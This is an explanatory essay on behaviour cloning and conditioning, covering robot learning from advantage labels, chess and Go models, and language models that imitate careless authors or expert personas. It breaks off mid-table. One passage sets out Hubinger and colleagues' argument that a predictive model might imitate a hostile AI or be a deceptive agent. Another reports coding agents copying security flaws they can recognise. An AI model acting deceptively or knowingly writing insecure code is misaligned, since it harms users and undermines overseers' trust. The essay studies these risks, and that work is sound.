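If nobody has earned the requested score, P(g | s) is 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. The data then don't determine what the policy should do, so its behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

Requesting a score can work well if it is within the range of recorded scores. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved scores were highly correlated on every task they plotted, and almost identical on some. Several of the datasets came from programs recorded throughout their training, so they covered many levels of skill.

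Emmons and colleagues got a different result with walking data from two programs, one mediocre and one expert. Requesting 100 points produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The policy could imitate either program but nothing in between, so the request only determined which one it imitated.

There is little evidence on requests for scores above those in the training data. On the submarine game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could ask Decision Transformer for a higher score than the best recorded attempt, and they took this as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. This is weak evidence about exceeding skilled play, because the model's average score was only 2.5% of a professional player's. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' stitching tests, when RvS was asked for a score that no attempt from the starting point had reached, it followed the demonstrators' usual behaviour.

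Extrapolating to new actions is also difficult. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a case where the best action is missing from the data. Decision Transformer had limited success there, while models that adjusted their actions to raise an estimated value could select actions that were not in the data.

A requested score can also leave the range by accident. When a program loses points, subtracting the negative reward from the score still requested raises that request, possibly above anything still achievable. Srivastava and colleagues saw this in a simulated moon landing and capped the request.

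The same uncertainty applies to chess models that take a rating as input. Maia-3 accepts ratings that no human holds, but a model may not play at the requested rating even when people do hold it. Without search, Allie played far below the requested rating against the strongest opponents.

### One result or many

Asking a model to play at a given chess rating is different from asking it to win, because a rating averages over many games. The group averages in ESPER are similar in this way.

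Suppose half of the records come from strong players, who find the best move in a certain position 80% of the time, and half from weak players, who find it 40% of the time. A plain clone that samples its moves finds it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the strong players win 60% of their games, the weak players win 40%, and this move hardly affects the result. Requesting a win then raises the clone's rate only to 64%, while requesting the strong players' rating raises it to 80%. On a site that pairs players of similar strength, both groups would win about half of their games, so requesting a win would not raise the rate.

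But a rating describes the player rather than the individual game, so a model told to play at a given rating also copies the mistakes that players of that strength make. If players rated 2000 blunder 10% of the time in some position, a clone that samples its moves at that rating will blunder there 10% of the time too. Labeling games by rating also gives a weak player's one brilliant ending a low label.

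A game's result is more informative about a move when that move decides the game. Suppose those players win half of their games when they avoid the blunder and a tenth when they make it. Only about 2% of their wins contain the blunder, so it could help to train a model on both rating and result, then ask it to play like someone rated 2000 who goes on to win.

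## Does marking single actions work better than marking whole attempts?

Labeling moves by the player's rating or the game's result gives all of a player's moves in a game the same label, even though a winner can blunder and a loser can play mostly good moves. Robot recordings also mix good and bad actions. If an operator drops a nut, picks it up again and places it over the rod, the attempt counts as a success. A policy cloned from successful attempts will learn the drop along with the recovery, while discarding the attempt removes both from the training data.

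Marking each action separately can keep the recovery without the drop. It requires a measure of how good a single action was. The usual one is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the demonstrators' usual behaviour in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the demonstrators' average return from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is their average return if they first take action a and then continue as usual. If a group of players wins 50% of games from some position, and 60% after making a certain move there, that move has an advantage of 10 percentage points. The demonstrators' own choices have an average advantage of zero in every situation.

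In practice, a neural network called a value function learns V by predicting, from each recorded situation, the return that followed. It learns from many attempts, so its predictions average out much of the luck in any single score. A program then estimates an action's advantage from how the prediction changes over the next N steps:

$$A(s_t,a_t) \approx \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

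Here r_k is the reward at step k. When the operator drops the nut, the predicted return falls, so the actions just before the drop get a negative advantage. Picking the nut up raises the prediction again, so the actions involved in picking it up get a positive advantage.

### Reweighting the demonstrators

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, proved that favouring actions with a higher advantage cannot make a policy worse than the demonstrators. The new policy multiplies the demonstrators' probabilities, π̂, by a weight f that depends on the advantage:

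$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,f(A(s,a))}{\sum_b \hat\pi(b\mid s)\,f(A(s,b))}$$

The weight can be any bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The proof has two steps.

1. Within one situation, Q and the weight rise together. For two such quantities, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages, a result known as Chebyshev's sum inequality. It follows that the new policy's average Q is at least V.
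2. Taking one action from the new policy and then continuing like the demonstrators is therefore at least as good as following them throughout. The same is true in the next situation, so the new policy can take over one step at a time without ever lowering the expected return.

Suppose demonstrators choose among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the actions have advantages of −1, 0 and 2.5. If the weights are 1, 2 and 4, the expected advantage rises from 0 to 0.79. Raising the weights to a higher power strengthens the effect:

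| Power | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain clone) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 65% | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 2.26 |

Top-choice play would always take the first action, which is the most popular and the worst. Weighting actions by advantage can therefore correct a common mistake that would survive a majority vote, as long as someone in the data did better. An action that nobody took still has zero probability, whatever its weight.

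The theorem assumes that the advantages are correct, that the program samples exactly from the reweighted policy, and that at least one action in each situation has a weight above zero. A strict rule that accepts only actions far above the average can leave some situations with no such action, and the data then don't determine what the policy does there. The guarantee only compares the policy with the demonstrators. It doesn't imply that a power of 2 beats a power of 1 over a whole attempt, because each advantage is calculated as if the demonstrators' usual behaviour follows the action.

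### Turning up the guidance

To put this into practice, Frans and colleagues label each recorded action as good or bad and train one network on all of them, hiding the label in 10% of the examples. The network learns both how demonstrators act in general and how they act when they act well. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities shows how strongly an action is associated with the good label, so it can serve as the weight:

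$$\pi_w(a\mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

The power w is the guidance strength. At 0 the policy is a plain clone, at 1 it follows the network's prediction for a good action, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the two. These networks build an action from random noise in several steps. At each step, the program computes the output with and without the label, then shifts the unlabeled output toward the labeled one by an amount set by w. The engineer can change w without retraining the network.

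In one set of tests, Frans and colleagues labelled an action good if its advantage was zero or more. A weight of 0 or 1 stays the same when raised to any positive power, so in theory every guidance strength above zero should have performed equally well. Raising it still improved performance, which the theorem doesn't explain.

On the recordings by all six robomimic operators, guidance succeeded 16.7% of the time on the Square task. Weighted regression, which multiplies each action's training loss by a weight based on its advantage, succeeded 3.3% of the time with a similar network. Mandlekar and colleagues' plain clones of the same operators did far better than either, although the networks and scoring differed. The test therefore shows that guidance made better use of a value function than weighted regression did, but not that it beat good cloning.

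The same technique works when the label is a goal. In a simulated cube-moving task that used camera images, raising its strength from 1 to 3 increased success from 13% to 37%. But on some tasks performance fell beyond a certain strength, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

Small errors can cause this. Suppose a plain clone gives a rare, useless movement a probability of 1%, and the network mistakenly gives it 5% when conditioned on the good label. At a strength of 1, the robot makes that movement 5% of the time, but at 3 it makes it 59% of the time. Rare actions are the most vulnerable because the network has few examples to learn their probabilities from.

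### A robot that practises

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used advantage labels to train a robot for household and factory work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the robot model and its training method, RECAP. The model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, with advantage labels on the actions. For each task they wanted it to master, the researchers then followed these steps:

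1. Train the model further on demonstrations of the task, labelling every action good.
2. Let the robot practise. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
3. Train the value function on all the recordings of the task so far. Each step costs one point and failure costs a large penalty, so in a successful attempt the value is minus the number of steps left.
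4. Estimate each action's advantage over the next 50 steps. If it exceeds a threshold, add the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
5. Retrain the model on all of these recordings, including the failures, and hide the label 30% of the time. Then run it with the label "Advantage: positive".

The researchers can repeat steps 2 to 5. They start each round from the original pretrained model, because building on the previous round's model risks gradual drift.

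Suppose the value function predicts that a task will take another 3,000 steps. If it predicts 2,900 more steps after the robot has taken 50, the robot has saved 50 steps, and the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50. If a fumble raises the prediction to 3,100 instead, the advantage is −150. A slow but successful movement can therefore get a negative label, which pushes the model towards speed as well as success.

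Amin and colleagues set the labeling threshold so that about 30% of the original human data and about 40% of the practice data counted as good. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the model already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% counted as good. They preferred a stricter threshold to strong guidance because strong guidance could make the robot's movements too aggressive. Where guidance helped, they used only moderate strengths of 1.5 to 2.5.

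The labels on the original human data were closer to marks on whole attempts. To label each action, the researchers compared the value function's prediction with the outcome of the rest of the attempt, instead of the next 50 steps. This needs only one prediction per action, but later successes and mistakes also affect the label, which makes it noisier.

### What practice adds

Amin and colleagues tested the model on folding T-shirts and shorts, folding more varied laundry, making a double espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They measured success within time limits of 200 to 600 seconds and throughput, the number of successes per hour. For the varied laundry, they scored only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

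Practice more than doubled throughput on the varied laundry and espresso tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

These gains are over a model that had already learned from labelled human data and then from demonstrations of the task. Amin and colleagues report that this starting model beat one trained on human data without labels. So labelling human data helped, but the doubling came from adding the robot's own attempts, which contain mistakes that human demonstrators may never make.

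The robot practiced on T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. It made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and its throughput rose by 50%. In box assembly, which included corrections, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled after the second, so one round isn't always enough.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this required no human interventions, but the appendix lists more than 600 correction episodes for the same experiment. The other T-shirt test is therefore better evidence for the effect of practice alone.

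Amin and colleagues also trained models on the practice data with weighted regression and with PPO, a common trial-and-error learning method that raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. On T-shirts and shorts, both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP, and neither easily improved on the model from before practice. The model trained with weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO was stable only when the researchers kept each change to the policy small.

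The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because both alternatives started from a model that had never learned from advantage labels. The researchers also didn't train a plain clone on the practice data. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from more relevant recordings.

### Corrections that always count as good

When an operator takes over, RECAP ignores the estimated advantage and labels every correction "Advantage: positive". Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. But they note that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

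If an operator grips a shirt badly while correcting the robot, the model learns that grip as an example of good behaviour. A slow correction is also labelled good, even though the value function might have given it a low score. The same applies to the task demonstrations in step 1, so the method removes demonstrators' errors less thoroughly than one might expect from its use of advantage labels. Later practice may still expose a copied mistake, because the value function does score the robot's own actions.

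### When every attempt succeeds

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested labels on recordings where marking whole attempts as successes or failures would be useless, because every attempt succeeded. Robots learned to stack bowls and to hang a key on a hook. For each task, they learned from 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made one or two mistakes and then recovered.

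The researchers changed how the labels are estimated. Their network takes two images from the same recording and predicts whether the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. It learns this from ordinary demonstrations, in which later images usually show the task closer to completion. The program then compares each moment in the training data with the one 50 frames earlier. If a bowl has slipped, the later image may look like an earlier stage of the task, so the action gets a bad label. This method measures progress, which isn't quite the same as advantage, since an action can make progress and still be worse than what demonstrators usually do.

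Wang and colleagues also changed how the labels enter the policy. In RECAP, the label is part of the text, so it passes through the language part of the model before it affects a movement. They instead fed the label directly into every layer of the network that produces the movements. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts per task.

| Training method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
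| Plain clone, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels from estimated progress within each stage, as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| New labels, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| New labels, fed into the movement network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The recordings with recoveries barely improved plain cloning, but they became useful once labels were added. The differences between the labelling methods are less certain. With only 30 attempts, the 95% interval for the best result on the key is 39% to 73%, which overlaps the interval of 19% to 51% for the stage-based labels.

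The test may also understate how well RECAP works. Wang and colleagues labelled the top 70% of actions good in their version, whereas RECAP's own cut-offs were much stricter. Neither quota suits these recordings. The new method labelled only 4% to 6% of the frames bad, so a rule that rejects 30% has to reject many good actions as well.

A further test compared labelling bad moments with deleting them. A robot had to open a wardrobe door, and each method had 50 attempts. A plain clone of all the recordings succeeded 34% of the time. Deleting the 5.7% of frames labelled bad raised this to 76%, and keeping them with their labels raised it to 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying a few bad moments, and keeping them added five more successes in 50 attempts. The labelled model was also faster, taking 43 seconds per success instead of 51.

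Lee and colleagues' influence score, by contrast, worked worse on single actions than on whole attempts. Marking single actions works only if the score rates every necessary part of a task fairly.

### The same recordings with and without labels

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, addressed recordings that contain a mistake followed by its repair. They gave successful attempts and repairs a value of 1, and the actions that led to the mistake a value of 0. For attempts that failed completely, they reduced an estimate of overall progress, V(τ), as the attempt went on:

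$$v_t = V(\tau)\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

Here t is the current step and T is the length of the attempt. Halfway through, the value has fallen to an eighth of V(τ). The early steps of a failed attempt, such as reaching for the right object, therefore still receive some value. After training, the robot always receives a requested value of 1.

Two models for towel folding were trained on the same recordings, with the same starting network and training budget, to isolate the effect of the labels. Some trials included a disturbance, such as a person moving an object or making the robot lose its grip.

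| Training | Success, no disturbance | Success, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of successful attempts | 40% | 20% |
| All recordings, without values | 20% | 20% |
| All recordings, with values | 70% | 70% |

Adding failures and recoveries without labels halved success in undisturbed trials, while adding them with labels helped. This comparison is the kind of control the RECAP experiments lacked, although it covers only one task and few trials.

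Whether labels helped depended on the dataset size. With only 50 recovery recordings per task, the labelled models succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials across four tasks. A simpler method, which cut out the mistakes and cloned the repairs as separate recordings, succeeded in 37.5%. The labelled models probably had too few examples of mistakes and repairs to learn the difference between them.

Liufu and colleagues also compared their method with the part of RECAP that learns from fixed recordings, using the same number of recoveries. On two tasks, RECAP averaged 75% without disturbances and 60% with them, while their method averaged 70% and 65%. These differences are too small to favour either method.

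### As bad demonstrations become more common

Weighted regression did poorly in the RECAP comparison, but a more cautious version can work. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original clone fixed and trains a small added network to adjust the random noise from which the clone builds its actions. Training gives more weight to recorded actions with a higher advantage, up to about 20 times the weight of those with the lowest.

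The gain depended on the advantages. On four simulated tasks with a robot hand, the method succeeded 62.2% of the time. Giving every action the same weight lowered this by 6.3 points, and shuffling the advantages at random lowered it by 6.9, so either change removed almost all of the improvement over the original clone. Keeping only the top half of the actions lowered the success rate by 2.0 points, so on these tasks selecting actions worked nearly as well as weighting them.

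On five real tasks, with 70 successful human demonstrations each, the method succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for the original clone. Two methods that adjusted the clone to directly raise the value function's predictions succeeded in 51 and 50, but the first method's lead over them was not statistically significant.

Tang and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the simulated hand demonstrations with noisy ones. The noise cut the demonstrating program's success rate from almost 100% to below 20%. Every method got worse as the noisy share rose, but their method still did better than plain cloning and the methods that followed the value function directly.

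When half of the demonstrations were noisy, the clean actions received on average about 2.3 times the weight of the noisy ones. This reduced the noisy actions' share of the total weight from 50% to about 30%. If the ratio stayed the same when 80% of the demonstrations were noisy, the noisy actions would still have 63% of the weight, so the policy would learn more from them than from the clean ones.

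## Do language models write like the typical author, and does asking for an expert help?

Researchers can label the actions in a few hundred robot recordings, but a language model learns from text by millions of authors, and nobody has marked most of it as good or bad. The model's first stage of training uses the same loss as behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action. A base model has had only this training, so it learns to imitate its authors. For example, it lowers its loss by continuing a beginner's program the way a beginner would.

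The models in chat and coding products also go through post-training. Developers train them further on selected answers, then reward answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic tests. This changes how a model writes by default, so a finding about base models may not hold for deployed ones.

### Guessing the author's skill

A base model doesn't write like the average of all authors, because the text so far contains clues about who is writing. An ideal predictor weights each type of author by how likely that type is, given those clues:

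$$P(x\mid c) = \sum_k P(k\mid c)\,P(x\mid k,c)$$

Here c is the text so far, x is the next piece of text, and k is a type of author. The clone with memory in the ten-step task did the same thing when it continued an attempt the way the attempt had started.

Suppose half of the programs in the data come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 5% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in 40%. With no clues about the author, an ideal predictor that samples its text writes a buggy function 22.5% of the time. After three correct functions by the same author the rate falls to 12%, and after three buggy ones it rises to 40%. The buggy functions are much stronger evidence because a careless programmer is 512 times as likely as a careful one to write three buggy functions in a row, whereas a careful programmer is only four times as likely as a careless one to write three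 correct functions in a row.

### Three buggy examples

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested for this effect in the original Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code. The researchers used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, that would often run without crashing but give a wrong answer. They then gave Codex each problem either on its own, after three correct solutions to other problems, or after three buggy ones.

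Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, as the calculation above would suggest. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which should remove many scattered mistakes, so the effect isn't just a product of random sampling.

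*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. It explains the growing gap as unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more of it, so a model that predicts more bugs after buggy code is imitating its data well.

The bugs may instead have confused the model. The Codex researchers think this is unlikely because public code contains many similar errors. But their test doesn't show whether Codex was estimating the author's skill.

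### A skill signal inside a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found an estimate of player skill in a small language model trained on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The model predicted one character at a time and never received the players' ratings. Karvonen trained a probe on the model's internal activations to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size.

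To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen averaged its internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference while the model played raised its skill signal, and subtracting it lowered the signal. Each of the model's scores in the table comes from 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

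| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Signal raised | Signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Twenty random moves look like a game between two very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. From these positions, the model played far worse than it could. Raising the skill signal multiplied the larger network's score by 2.6 without new training.

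From a normal start, the same change added less than three points. Karvonen suggests there was little room to improve, because the games in the training data had an average rating of 1690, already above the model's own ability. Raising the signal can recover skill that the context has suppressed but can't add skill the model never learned. Karvonen tried several ways of making the change and reported the best results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated.

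### Coding agents that copy old flaws

Codex and Karvonen's networks did not have the kind of post-training that deployed models receive. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, by giving them the code that came before 546 known bugs in Java projects. On average, a model completed 151 of the lines correctly and 149 with a bug. Of the buggy completions, 44% were identical to the original bug, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. Exact matches suggest that the models had memorised the faulty versions, which are public. The test is therefore better evidence of what was in the training data than of how a model responds to signs of a careless author.

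The closest recent counterpart to the Codex test is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026). They tested coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run programs. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, an agent had to fill in missing code where it was easy to introduce a memory error. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was.

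All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code in the insecure projects than in the secure ones, with gaps of 25 to 49 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided the memory error in 91% of its attempts in the secure projects and 42% in the insecure ones.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these errors. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time.

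This looks like the Codex result, but the agents seem to be copying particular patterns rather than inferring a careless author. In another test, they added a web application to a project that already contained several unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When they were secure, it rose by 4.4. But insecure applications made little difference when their flaws were of a kind that could not occur in the new application. If the agents had been inferring a careless author, any careless code should have made their own work worse.

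A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighbours, but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with this warning than with an instruction to follow the existing style, so the warning seems to make agents rely less on existing code, whether good or bad.

A more specific instruction works much better. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied choices where both options were correct, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. When the task asked an agent to follow existing conventions and all of the existing code used the option it did not choose by default, the agent switched to that option in 359 of 360 trials. A written rule that named the other option and gave it priority over existing code got the agent to use it in 59 of 60 trials. The agent used it in 38 trials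 when given a code example instead, and in none without guidance. But a developer can write such a rule only for a flaw that somebody has already noticed.

### Labels for good and bad text

The Codex researchers proposed two ways to deal with bad training code. The first is selection, which removes buggy or insecure code before training. The second is conditioning, which keeps all of the code but labels each piece by quality, then prompts the trained model with the "high quality" label.

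In the example of careful and careless programmers, a perfect label for the author would lower the bug rate from 22.5% to 5%, which is the careful programmers' own rate. If the label were wrong 20% of the time for both groups, a fifth of the code labeled careful would come from careless programmers. Asking for careful code would then give a bug rate of 12%, no better than showing the model three correct functions.

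Choosing better examples for a later round of training is similarly hard. The Codex paper notes that writing bug-free code is very hard for most people, so developers may have to find good examples with formal analysis or other automatic checks instead of paying people to write them.

Evidence on how much bad training data matters is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reviews 114 papers and finds 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in generated code, but lists controlled experiments that trace a fault to its cause as an open need. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compares models' programs with professional solutions by counting code smells, which are signs of poor design. The models' code had more of them, especially on the topics where the professionals' code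 was also at its worst. That pattern could come from imitation or from some topics being harder for everyone.

Chess offers a cleaner test of labels, because a rating attached to a game is a quality label for its moves. Maia-2 and Allie receive the rating as a number, while *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) puts it in an ordinary sentence. Siu and Istead started with a strong chess network trained to win, kept it fixed, and trained added layers to adjust its choices according to a text description of the players, the opening and sometimes the time limits.

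The text changed the network's play considerably. On 25,000 positions with varied instructions, the adjusted network matched 55.9% of the human players' moves, compared with 39.2% for the original. The probabilities of the leading moves generally changed smoothly as the requested rating rose. But for ratings far below 600, the lowest in the training data, the choices drifted back towards stronger play, probably because of the fixed network. Small changes in wording could also noticeably change the moves. Siu and Istead measured only agreement with recorded moves, so they don't show how many rating points an instruction adds or removes in real games.

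### "You are an expert"

Users of a deployed model usually cannot change its training, but they can ask it to answer as an expert. Early results were mixed, with some studies reporting that this improved reasoning. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, assigned roles to models from four families and found no overall improvement in accuracy on 2,410 factual questions. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have helped considerably, but automatic methods of choosing it in advance often did no better than picking a role at random.

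*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with answers that a program could check. Asking a model to answer as an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But adding an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. A change in accuracy after an expert prompt may therefore have little to do with expertise.

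*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) helps to separate knowledge from style. It reports that a short expert description lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a longer one lowered it to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, expert descriptions improved scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding and mathematics. In one case, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, then got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert. Models trained on worked reasoning improved under almost any role, related to the task or not, so the added text seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described.

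In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
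| Specialist chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The expert prompts made the answers sound more expert but less clear, and barely changed their accuracy. Part of the rise in depth may reflect length and vocabulary, since the specialist answers were longer and had more technical terms and caveats. The specialist role did slightly better on requests for advice, where caution has some value, and worse on requests for an explanation.

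The formula for guessing the author may explain why these prompts do so little. Suppose post-training has raised the weight on careful programmers from 50% to 95%. The bug rate is then 6.8%, and a prompt that raises the weight to 99% lowers it only to 5.4%. In a base model with a weight of 50%, the bug rate would be 22.5%, so the same prompt could lower it by more. This assumes that the prompt counts as evidence of skill. A sentence saying that the author is an expert is weaker evidence than three correct functions, because anyone can write it.

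All four studies used models that are small or well behind today's best. An expert prompt should help even less in models with stronger post-training, but these results don't establish that.

### Playing a weak student

Teachers in training can practise on simulated pupils, which need to make a child's mistakes and keep making them. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations in which a teacher talked to a language model playing a primary-school pupil. Each pupil had a written profile of its knowledge and misconceptions. Human reviewers had found that the model departed from the profile at least once in every conversation.

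Too much knowledge was the most common departure in each of the three lessons. In a lesson on subtraction, 66.9% of the departures involved knowledge or methods that the pupil wasn't supposed to have. In another 12.4%, the pupil was too self-aware, for example recognising its own misconception. Every conversation contained a departure, so these figures measure which kinds of error the models made, not how often they made them.

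Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments at which a simulated pupil had shown more knowledge than its profile allowed. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat only the teacher's question, it broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of cases. When they included the earlier conversation, it did so in between 70% and 90% of cases. Letting a newer model, GPT-5.5, reason more made the problem slightly worse in conversations.

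More capable models generally broke the profiles less often. However, all of the replayed cases were ones that GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which biases the comparison in favour of the other models. Another model would probably do better on these cases even if it were no better overall.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that simulated students drop their misconception at any hint of a correction, then work out the answer from the model's own knowledge. Maia-2 kept information about threats even at low ratings, but still chose the blunder. Its training rewarded predicting weak players' moves, whereas a chat model's post-training rewards correct answers.

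Training on mistakes can make the role more stable, but it can also spread the mistakes too widely. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to hold a single misconception, and the model also applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Including correct examples in the training set limited this. The model also needed the student's intermediate steps to learn the misconception, however many wrong final answers it was trained on. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) generates such steps without examples of human errors, by checking that each wrong answer is consistent with the misconception behind it. Training on these steps improved performance on three educational tasks.

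### Text better than any human could write

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues argue that requesting work beyond any human's ability could lead a model that purely predicts text to predict an AI author. Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of the texts on some subject, and one in a hundred of those texts reached the requested quality, compared with one in a million human texts. About 99% of the texts at that level would then come from AI systems. If the predicted author were a hostile AI, an accurate prediction of its writing could be as harmful as text the AI wrote itself.

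They propose asking instead for the work of people who solve the problem without help from AI. They argue that this has an advantage over having people do the work themselves, because the request can also specify that things turned out well, so that the model predicts a success instead of a typical attempt. This helps mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. They also accept that text by predicted humans could be unsafe, and that a model that seems only to predict might be a deceptive agent.

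The danger may not take this form, for two further reasons. First, the argument depends on the predictor reasoning correctly about text unlike anything in its training data. Real networks often produce familiar behaviour when a request falls outside the range of their data, as some return-conditioned policies did in control tasks. Second, AI authorship is no longer a sign of superhuman quality. Sun and colleagues cite a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code, so a model trained on recent code might predict an AI author even for routine work. The risk would then depend more on how those AI systems behave in the text they have written than on whether the author is human.

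The argument applies most directly to base models. Post-training rewards answers for being useful or correct, whoever might have written them, so a deployed model's guess about the author should have less influence on what it writes. Post-training doesn't remove imitation, since coding agents still copy flaws that they can recognise on review. But they copy those flaws from files they have just read, which isn't evidence that a demanding request would make them write like a hostile AI.

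## Which mistakes remain when the best people are copied perfectly?

Even with unlimited data from the best demonstrators, a clone that reproduces their behaviour exactly will make any mistakes they share. It may also make mistakes missed by the rater, the person, program or score used to judge which demonstrations were good. The board game Go offers evidence about the mistakes that experts share, because programs now play it far better than any person.

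### A clone and a self-taught player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it learned:

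1. A network receives the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone.
3. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network guides the next games, which makes the search stronger too.

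The network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger version of itself, and the rules of the game decide who won.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from the online server KGS. The table shows how well the networks predicted professional games. The last column is the mean squared error. Giving both players an even chance in every game would produce an error of 0.25.

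| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
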